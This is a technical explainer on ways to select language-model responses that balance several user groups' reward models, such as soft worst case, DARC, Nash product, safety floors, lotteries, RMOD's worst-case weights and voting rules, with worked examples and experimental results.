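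The selected response's lowest reward is guaranteed to be at most (log M)/g below s*, the highest minimum in the pool. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its average is also at most g/8 below the highest average, because S_g never exceeds the average and, by Hoeffding's lemma, is never more than g/8 below it. With three groups, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.10 requires g of at least 11 for the minimum and at most 0.8 for the average. No single g can guarantee both, because in some pools no response is within 0.10 of both the highest minimum and the highest average.

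### Setting the parameter

A developer can set g by deciding how much more a small gain should count for a worse-off group. If one group's reward is Δ lower than another's, a small gain for it counts exp(gΔ) times as much. At g = 3.3, a small gain for a group at 0.30 counts about five times as much as the same gain for a group at 0.80. If the developer thinks it should count twice as much, g is 1.4 and the rule returns B. If ten times as much, g is 4.6 and the rule returns C.

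The value of g depends on the scale of the rewards. If scores run from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, the choice switches from B to C at g = 0.33. Adding the same constant to every group's rewards doesn't change the choice, but adding different constants for different groups can, as with the plain minimum.

The formula can also weight groups by size. If pₘ is group m's share of users, Σₘ pₘ exp(−g rₘ) replaces the equal-weight mean. With shares of 70%, 20% and 10% in the fever example, B remains the choice until g reaches about 9.2.

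Softening the minimum also makes it harder for one group to veto a response. When the fourth group, which dislikes nearly all medical advice from a machine, joins the original three with equal weight, the rule chooses B if g is below about 12.9 and A if it is above. The fourth group's dislike of B therefore decides the outcome only when that group gets a lot of extra weight.

### DARC

A developer can also apply the soft worst case to the opinions of individual raters. *DARC* does this in three steps.

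1. Collect several scores for each candidate. These can be ratings from different people. Without such ratings, a language model rewords the response several times without changing its meaning, and a reward model scores each version.
2. Compute each candidate's entropic value, V = −(1/β) log[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−β Rᵢ)], where R₁ to Rₙ are its n scores. This is the soft worst case over scores, with β in place of g.
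3. Subtract V from the candidate's mean score. The difference is called the risk premium. It is zero when all the scores agree and roughly β/2 times their variance when they differ a little.

The basic rule returns the candidate with the highest V. A variant called DARC-τ first discards every candidate whose risk premium exceeds a cap τ, but keeps the whole pool if every candidate exceeds it. DARC-ε takes all candidates whose V is within ε of the highest and returns the one whose scores have the lowest standard deviation. By default, β is 1, ε is 0.25, and τ is the 25th percentile of the risk premiums in the pool, so DARC-τ keeps about a quarter of the candidates.

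One prompt in the study asked whether (AB)ᵀ equals AᵀBᵀ or BᵀAᵀ for two matrices. Five people rated a long, correct answer 3, 8, 6, 7 and 6, and a shorter correct one 7, 7, 8, 8 and 7. The mean ratings are 6.0 and 7.4. With β = 1, the entropic values are 4.5 and 7.3, so the gap doubles. On a ten-point scale, β = 1 is already strict, because it corresponds to g = 10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

With several reward models, DARC standardises each model's scores within the pool, computes V separately for each model, and combines the results using a second soft worst case with parameter γ. The cap then applies to the highest risk premium among the models. If each reward model represents a group, β sets how strongly DARC penalises disagreement among one model's scores, and γ sets how strongly it penalises disagreement between groups.

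### Few ratings and real disagreement

Scores can vary for two reasons that call for different treatment. A few ratings may not give an accurate estimate of a response's true average, and people may want different things. Collecting more ratings solves only the first problem.

For the first problem, *DARC* gives a lower confidence bound. Suppose K candidates each have n independent ratings between a and b, with observed mean μ̂ and standard deviation σ̂. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean μ of every candidate satisfies

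μ ≥ μ̂ − σ̂ √(2L/n) − 7(b − a)L / (3(n − 1)), where L = log(2K/δ).

The proof applies a known inequality, the empirical Bernstein bound, to each candidate with a failure probability of δ/K. The probability that any of the K bounds fails is then at most δ. The last term is the same for all candidates, so choosing the highest bound means choosing the highest value of μ̂ − λσ̂, with λ = √(2L/n). (Mean minus disagreement is also used as a defence against reward-model error.)

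The bound is useful only with many ratings per candidate. With 16 candidates, five ratings each on a scale from 0 to 10, and δ = 0.05, the last term alone is about 38 points, so the bound guarantees nothing. With 1,000 ratings per candidate and a standard deviation of 1, the two penalties together are about 0.26 points. With few ratings, the result supports only the form of the rule.

A hypothetical example shows how the two kinds of caution differ. Half of all users rate one response 10 and half rate it 4, while everyone rates a second response 6.9. The first has the higher mean, 7.0, and the confidence-bound rule chooses it once there are about 12,000 ratings per candidate. The entropic rule with β = 1 never chooses it, because its value under that rule stays at 4.7, below the second response's 6.9, however many people rate it.

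Neither rule can protect a group that has no raters. If 10% of users belong to a group and five raters are drawn at random, there is a 59% chance that none of them comes from that group.

### DARC's results with human raters

The researchers generated responses with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two small open-weight models, for prompts from the benchmarks MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. The other selection methods included ordinary best-of-K; RBoN, which favours responses to which the base model assigns high probability; and DeAL, which looks ahead during generation. The researchers also retrained the generator with rDPO, a method designed for noisy preference data.

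In the human evaluation on MT-Bench, five people rated each response from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had chosen it. Some raters' scores guide the selection and other raters evaluate the result, so a rule gets no credit for picking a response that the first group happened to overrate.

| Method | Mean rating | Standard deviation across raters | Worst tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
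| DeAL | 7.83 | 0.72 | 7.08 |
| RBoN | 7.71 | 0.62 | 7.26 |
| DARC | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| DARC-τ | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 |
| DARC-ε | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |
| rDPO with best-of-K | 8.17 | 0.69 | 7.20 |
| rDPO with DARC-ε | 8.15 | 0.58 | 7.60 |

DARC-ε did better than the other selection methods on all three measures. Retraining with rDPO gave a slightly higher mean, and adding DARC-ε to the retrained model improved its worst tenth and barely changed the mean.

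The higher mean is surprising for a cautious rule. If best-of-K had used the true average ratings, no other rule could have achieved a higher mean from the same pool. The scores it used must therefore have been wrong for some responses, and DARC-ε apparently avoided some of the resulting bad choices. The same figures for DARC-ε appear in a comparison of rewording methods, which suggests that a reward model's scores for reworded responses guided the selection here and that people only judged the selected responses.

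The last column covers the prompts with the lowest average ratings, which may not be the prompts where a minority was badly served. The smaller standard deviation is better evidence about how minorities were served, because it means raters disagreed less about the chosen responses.

DARC-ε's gain grew with how much raters disagreed about the best-of-K response. The researchers sorted 500 prompts into five equal groups by this disagreement. DARC-ε raised the mean rating by 0.13 points in the group with the least disagreement, where 80 of the 100 prompts were ties, and by 1.04 points in the group with the most. However, its overall gain was 0.52 points in the main results but only 0.13 in a separate analysis of human ratings for 500 prompts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

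The study also reports a "Tradeoff" score, which is the mean minus 1.99 times the standard deviation. Two of the printed scores for the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement do not fit this formula. Basic DARC has a mean of 8.18 and a standard deviation of 0.74, which gives about 6.71, not the printed 7.00. DARC-ε has 8.34 and 0.65, which gives about 7.05, not the printed 7.34. With these corrections, DARC-ε still beats the other selection methods applied to the original generator, but basic DARC falls behind DARC-τ, which has 6.81. The score rewards low disagreement, which DARC-ε selects for, and the researchers treat it only as supporting evidence.

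### Rewording as a substitute for disagreement

In a test with three reward models, DARC-ε had a higher combined score than best-of-K on 296 of 500 prompts, tied on 168 and lost on 36. It also won more often than it lost under each model separately. The test used the same three models to select the responses and to score them, so the result is weak evidence that users would prefer DARC-ε's responses.

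In this test, "disagreement" meant sensitivity to rewording. Measuring it required scoring eight rewordings of each response, which added only about 2% to the total running time. Sensitivity to rewording also tracks human disagreement fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.65, or 0.41 after adjusting for response length and mean score. Of the 100 prompts with the highest sensitivity, 64 were also among the 100 with the most human disagreement, compared with 20 expected by chance.

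The amount raters disagree about a response does not always match how much the reward model's score changes when the response is reworded or reformatted. Raters agreed about a response to a riddle about overtaking the runner in second place, which has one correct answer, but changes in the response's formatting moved the reward model's score sharply. Raters disagreed widely about a probability calculation that broke off before the final answer, while the reward model scored every rewording about the same.

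The basic rule can miss conflicts between groups. One group may love a response that another hates, while a single reward model gives every rewording the same score, so the rule applies no penalty. Penalising this conflict requires ratings from both groups or a reward model for each.

### The product of the rewards

Another compromise is to return the candidate with the highest product of the M rewards. Economists call the product Nash welfare, after John Nash, whose 1950 theory of bargaining maximises the product of each side's gains. In the fever example, the products are 0.034 for A, 0.216 for B, 0.165 for C and 0.162 for D, so the rule returns B.

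The product, the average and the minimum all belong to one family, the p-means, which *Balancing Act* (2024) uses to choose among candidates written by a language model:

f_p(y) = [(1/M) Σₘ rₘ(x, y)ᵖ]^(1/p).

The power mean of the rewards, with exponent p, equals the average at p = 1. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p goes to minus infinity. The geometric mean ranks candidates in the same order as the product. All rewards must be positive. In the fever example, the choice changes from B to C at about p = −0.7. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) uses power means to train a model on several groups' preferences.

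Under the product, a small gain counts in inverse proportion to the group's current reward. A gain at 0.30 counts 2.7 times as much as the same gain at 0.80, a smaller ratio than under the soft worst case at g = 3.3. Switching from B to C would double group 3's reward but multiply group 1's by 0.69 and group 2's by 0.56. The product would fall to 0.76 times its value for B, so the rule keeps B.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, their product is never higher than the lowest reward. The max-min choice has a product of at least s*ᴹ, so the response with the highest product gives every group at least that much. With s* = 0.50, this guarantee is 0.125 for three groups but only 0.001 for ten. When all rewards are positive, the product rule never selects a Pareto-dominated response, because the response that dominates it has a higher product.

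Multiplying one group's rewards by a positive constant does not change the product rule's choice, as *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes. If group 3's scores double, every product doubles and the rule still returns B. Such scaling can change the soft worst case's choice. Adding a constant to all rewards does not, though it can change the product rule's choice. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) draws the same contrast between two families of inequality measures in economics, Kolm-Atkinson and Kolm-Pollak.

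The developer therefore has to decide what counts as zero. If a reward of 0.20 meant no benefit, subtracting 0.20 from each reward would leave B and C tied, with products of 0.042. With a slightly higher zero point, C would win. In bargaining theory, zero is what each side gets without an agreement. For a language model, the equivalent could be the reward of a typical base-model response, in which case the rule should first discard any candidate that leaves a group below that level. Raw Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero and can be negative. The log-sigmoid sum used by Wang and colleagues avoids this problem because probabilities do have one.

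In the experiment by Bakker and colleagues, the product had no reliable advantage over the average or the minimum.

### Floors on the other rewards

A developer may care most about one reward and want the others only to be good enough. The rule then applies floors only to the other rewards and, among the candidates that meet them, picks the one with the highest main reward. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) calls this satisficing alignment, after Herbert Simon's theory that people often look for an acceptable option instead of the best one.

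Suppose the system maximises group 1's reward in the fever example and sets the same floor for the rewards of groups 2 and 3. It returns A for a floor of up to 0.20, B for a floor above 0.20 and up to 0.30, and C for a floor above 0.30 and up to 0.50. No candidate qualifies above 0.50. A floor can make the system select C, which no weighted average can do. Each floor can use its own group's units, so the rule does not need a common scale, but the developer has to decide which reward to maximise.

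Judgments of sample responses can help set a floor. The researchers drew 20 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model, scored them with a harmlessness model on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so the researchers suggest −12 as a floor.

That percentage describes typical responses. A floor guarantees only the safety score, so harmful responses can still pass, and selection for helpfulness may favour them. Suppose 10% of passing responses are harmful and the helpfulness model always scores these highest. A pool of 16 independent passing responses would contain at least one harmful response 81% of the time, and the rule would then return a harmful one. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) uses the term "safety hacking" for cases where the selected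 response passes the learned safety check but breaks the true constraint.

A floor on the expected reward is weaker than a floor on each response. Tossing a coin between B and D gives group 3 an expected reward of 0.60, which meets a floor of 0.50, but half the time the group gets 0.30. SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, uses floors on expected rewards while the model writes. At each step, it estimates the rewards that each of ten possible next tokens would eventually lead to and computes a weight for each floor. It then makes tokens with a high weighted sum of estimated rewards more likely. A floor that is met with room to spare gets a weight of zero. The researchers bound the loss in an objective that combines the main reward and the floors, but this does not guarantee that a finished response meets any floor.

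The experiments compared SITAlign with an earlier method that combines a separate language model for each objective using fixed weights. The harmlessness floor was set so that GPT-4 rated SITAlign's responses at least as harmless as the baseline's half the time. At that floor, SITAlign's win-or-tie rate for helpfulness was 22.3% higher than the weighted method's. The weighted method scored higher on harmlessness, so SITAlign is better only if that floor is strict enough. Raising the floor reduced helpfulness, while harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off.

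A developer can subtract a penalty from the main reward instead of enforcing a floor directly. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) estimates the size of the penalty on a small calibration set, so that the expected cost, such as harmfulness, stays within a limit. For best-of-N, the resulting score is a weighted sum of reward and cost, which could never select C in the fever example.

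A penalty that applies only below the floor can select C. Suppose the score is group 1's reward minus λ times the total amount by which groups 2 and 3 fall below 0.50. C has no shortfall, so its score stays at 0.55. B's score drops to 0.80 − 0.20λ, so C wins once λ exceeds 1.25. This score still ranks all the candidates if none of them meets the floor. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty for exceeding a cost limit and reports over 90% safe responses with ten samples, compared with 60% for an earlier method, Safe RLHF. If the reward and cost models make errors, drawing more samples may no longer lead to the best response.

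## Lotteries and worst-case weights

A system can also set a probability for each candidate and choose at random. Suppose there are two candidates, one with rewards of 1 and 0 for two groups and the other with 0 and 1. Either candidate alone leaves one group with 0, while a coin toss between them gives each group an expected reward of 1/2. Kawase and Sumita (2018), in *Randomized Strategies for Robust Combinatorial Optimization*, give the same example as a reason to randomise when the objective is unknown.

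### The best lottery over a pool

Let qᵢ be the probability that the lottery returns candidate yᵢ. Group m's expected reward is then Σᵢ qᵢ rₘ(x, yᵢ). The best lottery solves a linear program:

maximise t, subject to Σᵢ qᵢ rₘ(x, yᵢ) ≥ t for every group m, with Σᵢ qᵢ = 1 and every qᵢ ≥ 0.

At the solution, t is the lowest expected reward of any group. With 16 candidates and three groups, the program has 17 unknowns, and standard software solves it almost instantly. Kawase and Sumita note that some optimal lottery uses no more options than there are objectives, so a lottery for three groups never needs more than three responses.

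In the fever example, the best lottery returns B half the time and D half the time. The groups' expected rewards are then 0.60, 0.675 and 0.60. The lowest is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for C, the max-min choice. The average across the groups is also higher, at 0.625 compared with 0.55 for C.

The best lottery never guarantees less than the best fixed choice, because a fixed choice is a lottery with one probability equal to 1. A lottery's lowest expected reward cannot exceed its average across groups, which cannot exceed the highest average of any candidate. With rewards between 0 and 1, the gain over max-min selection is therefore at most (1 − 1/M)(1 − s*), where s* is the highest minimum in the pool. The same limit applies to the average reward that max-min selection gives up. The gain reaches this limit if there are M candidates and each scores 0 for a different group and 1 for all the others.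 In the fever example, the gain is 0.10.

A lottery sometimes has no advantage over a fixed choice. If two groups rank responses in opposite order, a coin toss between their favourites gives each group an expected quantile of 0.50. Returning the middle candidate gives the same expected quantile, and neither group risks getting a response from the bottom of its ranking.

*Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* applies the linear program to a pool of 55 system prompts. It also requires the average loss across groups and quality measures to be at most 0.5% above that of the prompt with the best average. A similar condition in the fever example would limit how much the lottery lowers the average reward. If the average must be at least 0.65, the best lottery returns B 80% of the time and D 20%, and group 3's expected reward falls from 0.60 to 0.42.

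The study tested five language models on medical and consumer-finance questions. Compared with using no system prompt, the lottery reduced the worst loss by 13.7% and the average loss by 13.1%. Much of this reduction may come from having a suitable system prompt at all. In a more direct test against methods that select one prompt, the lottery did better on the worst-served quarter of the combinations of group and quality measure, for all five models in both domains. The lottery's guarantee holds exactly only for the questions used to set its probabilities.

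### Worst-case weights

John von Neumann's minimax theorem links the best lottery to a set of weights:

max_q minₘ Σᵢ qᵢ rₘ(x, yᵢ) = min_w maxᵢ Σₘ wₘ rₘ(x, yᵢ).

The weights that solve the right-hand side are the worst-case weights. A user with these weights is the hardest to please, because even the best candidate is worth only as much to them as the lottery guarantees to every user.

In the fever example, group 2 expects more than 0.60 from the best lottery, so its worst-case weight is zero. The lottery uses both B and D, so these two must have the same weighted average. If w is group 1's weight and 1 − w is group 3's, then 0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.4w + 0.9(1 − w), which gives w = 0.6. The worst-case weights for groups 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 0.6, 0 and 0.4.

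| Candidate | Group 1 | Group 3 | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

No lottery can guarantee more than 0.60. A lottery's lowest expected reward cannot be higher than its weighted reward, which is an average of the numbers in the last column and is therefore at most 0.60.

The theorem describes a game in which one player picks a response and an opponent picks the weights. If the opponent sees the response first, the player can secure only 0.50, by choosing C. If the opponent must pick the weights first, the player can secure 0.60. A lottery also secures 0.60, because the opponent may know the probabilities but not which response was drawn.

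### Before and after the draw

The lottery guarantees every group an expected reward of at least 0.60, but a group's actual reward can be lower. Group 3 gets 0.30 if the system draws B, and group 1 gets 0.40 if it draws D. Economists call standards for expected rewards *ex ante* and standards for actual outcomes *ex post*. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026), a study of where to place a shared facility, compares the highest expected cost for any person with the expected value of the highest cost. The table makes the same comparison for rewards and adds the lowest reward that any group could get.

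| Rule | Lowest expected reward | Expected lowest reward | Lowest possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Always C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Always D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Half B, half D | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

No lottery can beat max-min selection in the last two columns. Every candidate's lowest reward is at most s*, so the average of these lowest rewards under any lottery is also at most s*.

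*When to Ask a Question* (2026) uses a similar argument for a chatbot that can ask the user for information before it answers. When welfare depends on the response the user actually receives, some fixed response does at least as well as any random one. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) proves a related result for goods that arrive one at a time and must be divided fairly. If every outcome of a randomized method meets a fairness standard, some deterministic method meets it too, as long as the sequence of goods does not depend on the random draws.

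Which standard is right depends partly on whether a fair chance has value in itself. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used this question to challenge Harsanyi's argument for maximising the sum of utilities. In a common illustration, two patients need the same kidney equally and would benefit equally from it. Many people think a coin toss is fairer than just giving the kidney to one of them. But either way, one patient gets the kidney and the other does not, so someone who judges only the outcomes has no reason to prefer the toss.

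The argument for a lottery is weaker when the pool contains a reasonable compromise. A kidney can't be divided between patients, but this pool includes C, which gives group 3 a reward of 0.60. If a coin toss selects B instead, a parent in that group gets 0.30, half as much, and never sees the toss.

The expected reward may also be a poor measure of what a gamble is worth. Suppose a parent cannot use an answer with a score below 0.50. C is then usable for every group. B is usable for groups 1 and 2, and D only for group 3, so the lottery gives each group a usable answer half the time. Reward models learn from choices between responses, not between gambles, so their scores do not show whether an even chance of 0.90 or 0.30 is worth as much as a certain 0.60. Max-min selection does not need this information, because applying the same increasing function to every group's scores never changes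 which response it selects, although it can change which lottery is best.

Randomising can have benefits that the groups' rewards do not measure. Halpern and colleagues point out that sampling from a mixture preserves variety over repeated use, which is valuable in creative work. Aligned models otherwise tend to repeat a small set of high-reward responses.

If a system uses a lottery, ordinary software should make the draw rather than the language model. According to earlier studies cited in *Sample What You Say* (2026), language models are poor at generating random numbers, and aligned models are worse at this than their base models.

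Learning the user's group can help more than any lottery. In the example with rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), a system that knows the group can give every user a reward of 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) makes this point with two equally common types of user, for whom the best fixed lottery gives an average reward of 1/2.

### One prompt or many

A system that answers many prompts can balance the groups without a lottery. If it returns B to one parent and D to the next, the groups' average rewards over the two prompts are 0.60, 0.675 and 0.60, but the lowest reward is 0.30 on one prompt and 0.40 on the other. Returning C both times gives a lowest reward of 0.50 on each prompt.

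One standard averages each group's rewards over prompts and then takes the minimum across groups, while the other takes the minimum on each prompt and then averages. The first result is never lower than the second. A weighted average is the same in either order, so the distinction does not affect averaged selection. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) explains that in reinforcement learning with several rewards, the best strategy can depend on whether a nonlinear measure of utility applies to the average outcome, to each whole run or to each single reward.

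The difference can be large. In an example from *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), one strategy has an expected return 50% higher than another's on both objectives, but zero utility in every run. The survey recommends judging the average when a strategy is used many times and the rewards accumulate, for example because the same person uses it each time. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) recommends judging each run when only one run matters to the user. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment plan that trades a cure against side effects, where each patient cares about their own outcome, not the average.

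A parent who asks one question about a sick child is in the same position as the patient, but someone who asks a coding assistant for a hundred small edits a day may care more about the average result. *Equilibrium Computation and Robust Optimization in Zero Sum Games with Submodular Structure* (2017) makes a similar case for randomising when a decision maker will act several times and wants a high total reward.

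Some requirements apply to averages. *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026) considers lotteries over versions of a model, with a regulator who caps harmful replies at 0.3%. Each stakeholder accepts any lottery whose expected score meets their threshold. A single demanding stakeholder can make it impossible to satisfy everyone, so the method looks for the lottery that the fewest stakeholders reject. If each group in the fever example required an expected reward of at least 0.65, no lottery would satisfy all three, but always returning B would satisfy groups 1 and 2.

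An average over prompts can also hide a serious problem on some of them. Group 3 could average 0.60 by getting 0.90 on every cooking question and 0.30 on every medical one. *APPA* (2026), a training method for several groups, averages each group's scores across all test questions and reports the lowest average. That number would not reveal the low medical scores, but measuring the lowest reward on each prompt would.

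A system can serve every group on average by changing the weights as it goes. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) study an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in another place. They show that no fixed weighting of the rewards ensures that the agent learns to do this. Their method raises the weight of a requirement when recent rewards fall short of it and lowers the weight when they exceed it. If some strategy meets every requirement with room to spare, the long-run averages meet all the requirements with probability 1. The main reward also comes close to the best possible, and closer still with smaller weight changes.

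In the fever example, the system starts with equal weights. For each prompt, it returns the candidate with the highest weighted reward, multiplies each group's weight by exp(−r), where r is the reward that group just received, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The first choice is B, which raises group 3's weight from 0.33 to 0.46, so the second choice is D. If the same four candidates come up every time, each pair of prompts produces one B and one D, and the long-run averages match those of the best lottery. The system has to keep updating the weights, because fixed weights would return the same candidate every time unless candidates tied. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also warn that stopping the updates and keeping the last weights loses the guarantee.

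### RMOD: worst-case weights during generation

Son and colleagues presented Robust Multi-Objective Decoding (RMOD) at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The method looks for worst-case weights while the model is writing. It builds a response in blocks of several tokens and treats the choice of each block as a game.

Let π(z) be the probability that the base model writes block z next. Let Vₘ(z) be the expected final reward for objective m if z comes next and the base model writes the rest. One player chooses new probabilities ρ for the next block, and an opponent chooses the weights:

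max_ρ min_w { λ Σₘ wₘ Vₘ(ρ) − KL(ρ ‖ π) },

where Vₘ(ρ) is the average of Vₘ(z) when z is drawn from ρ. The KL term keeps the new probabilities close to the base model's, and a larger λ allows them to move further away.

For fixed weights, the solution is the same adjustment as for weights set by the user: ρ_w(z) = π(z) exp(λ Σₘ wₘ Vₘ(z))/Z(w), where Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals log Z(w) − KL(ρ ‖ ρ_w), so it is highest at ρ = ρ_w, which leaves log Z(w). The minimax theorem allows the opponent to move first, so the worst-case weights are

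w* = argmin_w log Σ_z π(z) exp(λ Σₘ wₘ Vₘ(z)).

This problem is convex, so any local minimum is the global one. It has only one unknown per objective, however many blocks are possible. The derivative of log Z(w) with respect to wₘ is λ times objective m's expected value under ρ_w. At the solution, all objectives with a positive weight therefore have the same expected value, and those with zero weight have an equal or higher one. The fever lottery has the same pattern, with expected values of 0.60 for groups 1 and 3 and 0.675 for group 2.

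In practice, RMOD cannot evaluate every possible block, so it works with a sample:

1. Draw K blocks from the base model.
2. Predict the final reward for each block and objective.
3. Start with equal weights and update them a fixed number of times.
4. Append the block with the highest weighted value Σₘ wₘ Vₘ(z), and repeat from step 1 until the response is complete.

Each update multiplies objective m's weight by exp(−η gₘ), where η is the step size and

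gₘ = Σₖ π(zₖ) exp(λ Σⱼ wⱼ Vⱼ(zₖ)) λ wₘ Vₘ(zₖ).

From equal weights, an objective with high predicted values loses weight fastest, so the ones doing worst gain influence.

The predictions come from value functions. Son and colleagues sampled four base-model responses to each training prompt and scored them with the reward models. They then trained a small network based on GPT-2 to predict these final scores from partial responses, with one output for each objective. Its predictions assume that the base model will finish the response, although RMOD also chooses the later blocks.

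They tested values of λ from 0.1 to 10. Low values gave results similar to equal weights, while high values concentrated on the worst reward, harmlessness. In the exact solution, by contrast, a very small λ keeps ρ close to the base model and puts all the worst-case weight on the group that the base model serves worst. If the base model gives the four fever responses equal probability, the groups average 0.65, 0.51 and 0.50, so all the weight goes to group 3. The tested results at low λ probably resemble equal weights because the update starts from equal weights and takes smaller steps when λ is small.

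### The last step does not keep the guarantee

The solution to the game is a set of probabilities, but RMOD's last step returns the block with the highest weighted value. Suppose each block is a complete response, the predictions are exact, and λ is so large that the KL penalty hardly matters. In the fever example, the weights are then close to 0.6, 0 and 0.4, and B and D nearly tie, so a tiny difference decides which one RMOD returns. If it returns B, group 3 gets 0.30, and if it returns D, group 1 gets 0.40. RMOD never returns C, because no weighting selects it.

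The last step keeps neither guarantee. Drawing a response with the game's probabilities would keep the one that holds before the draw, and choosing the response with the highest minimum reward would keep the one that holds after it. Son and colleagues describe the step as an approximation that avoids further calls to the language model and the value functions.

The gap matters when candidates tie at the worst-case weights. If a single candidate has the highest weighted reward at those weights, the best lottery puts all its probability on that candidate, which is therefore also the max-min choice. For example, with rewards of (0.9, 0.2), (0.7, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9), equal weights are worst-case weights, and the middle candidate has the highest weighted reward, 0.70. A developer can therefore look for near-ties between candidates that serve different groups, where the weighted choice may leave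 one group much worse off than a compromise candidate in the same pool would.

Choosing a response in many short blocks may reduce the problem, because RMOD recomputes the weights for each block. If the first sentences about fever are direct but contain no warnings, the predicted reward for group 3 falls and the next block is more likely to include some. With one block per response, RMOD cannot correct the choice later. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' theorem does not guarantee that this correction works, because it concerns rewards that accumulate over time, whereas RMOD's reward models score only the finished response.

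### Experiments with RMOD

All the experiments used gemma-2-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter model from Google, as the base model. Son and colleagues ran them on about a thousand prompts from each of three datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, UltraFeedback with five objectives, and ValuePrism with up to ten values. The main baseline was the same block-by-block method with equal weights.

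The table gives results on the helpfulness and harmlessness data with 16 candidates per block. The reward models score the responses. The KL figures are upper bounds on each method's KL divergence from the base model.

| Method | Tokens per block | Worst-case reward | KL bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMOD | 16 | 1.27 | 27.7 |
| Equal weights | 16 | 1.12 | 28.1 |
| RMOD | 256 | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| Equal weights | 256 | 0.71 | 2.9 |

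A block of 256 tokens is a complete response here. Worst-case weights helped at both lengths, but shortening the blocks made a bigger difference. Shorter blocks also allowed a much larger departure from the base model. With 16-token blocks and two candidates, RMOD had a KL bound of 2.9 and a worst-case reward of 0.68. With 16 complete responses, it reached 0.80 at a similar bound but generated far more tokens.

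On UltraFeedback, RMOD and the other block-by-block methods did best with blocks of 16 or 32 tokens and worst with blocks of four. Son and colleagues suggest that the value functions cannot reliably distinguish between such short blocks.

In one prompt from the helpfulness and harmlessness data, a user asked the model what the ugliest part of its body was. With equal weights, the response scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness. RMOD's response scored 1.41 for harmlessness and 1.15 for helpfulness, because it added reasons why ugliness is subjective and suggested support for people with body image problems. Son and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the method, so it does not show how often such improvements occur.

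On ValuePrism, RMOD had a higher worst-case reward than equal weights, and the difference stayed roughly constant as the number of values rose to ten.

The advantage was smaller in the GPT-4o test of helpfulness and harmlessness, where RMOD won 59.1% of the time and equal weights won 57.6%. RMOD did clearly better than plain max-min selection among 16 complete responses, at 52.6%, but barely better than selection by helpfulness alone, at 58.5%. These results do not isolate the effect of the final choice, because plain max-min selection used reward-model scores for complete responses, while RMOD used predicted values for short blocks. A better test would use the same sampled blocks and value functions for both methods, and change only whether the system picks the highest weighted value or the highest minimum.

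RMOD's running time was within 4.5% of other block-by-block methods, because finding a few weights takes little work compared with running the language model. Working in blocks makes RMOD about three times as slow as best-of-N, but training can avoid this slowdown. Son and colleagues trained the base model on RMOD's responses to 16,000 prompts, and it then reached a worst-case reward of 1.00 with a single sample. A model they trained directly on the equal-weight average of the two rewards reached 0.78.

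## Voting among reward models

Voting rules use only the order in which each reward model ranks the pool, so they don't depend on the scale of each group's scores, unlike the average, the minimum and RMOD's worst-case weights.

### Counting the ballots

In the fever example, each group's reward model casts one ballot:

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
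| 2 | B | C | D | A |
| 3 | D | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it on each ballot. B gets 6 points, C 5, D 4 and A 3, so B wins.

Copeland's method takes a majority vote between each pair of candidates and returns the candidate with the most wins. B beats each of A, C and D by two groups to one, so it wins again. A candidate that beats every other is called a Condorcet winner, and Copeland's method always returns it.

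Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the candidate with the fewest first places and passes its votes to each voter's next remaining choice. C has no first places, so it is removed first, although it came second under both other rules. A, B and D then tie with one vote each. B wins if A or D is removed next, since either one's vote passes to B, while D wins if B is removed next and its vote passes to D. Parallel-universe tie-breaking follows every possible order of removal and lists all the winners, here B and D, but another rule must choose between them.

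The Borda count is a form of averaged selection. Dividing a candidate's points from one group by the number of rival candidates gives the share of rivals that the group ranks below it. This share estimates the candidate's quantile among base-model responses. The Borda winner is the candidate with the highest share, averaged across groups.

### Majorities and minorities

Returning B gives group 3 a reward of only 0.30. Group 3's ballot ranks C one place above B but does not record that C is worth twice as much to that group. If 51% of users rank the responses in the opposite order from the other 49%, all three rules always return the larger group's favourite, as averaging does.

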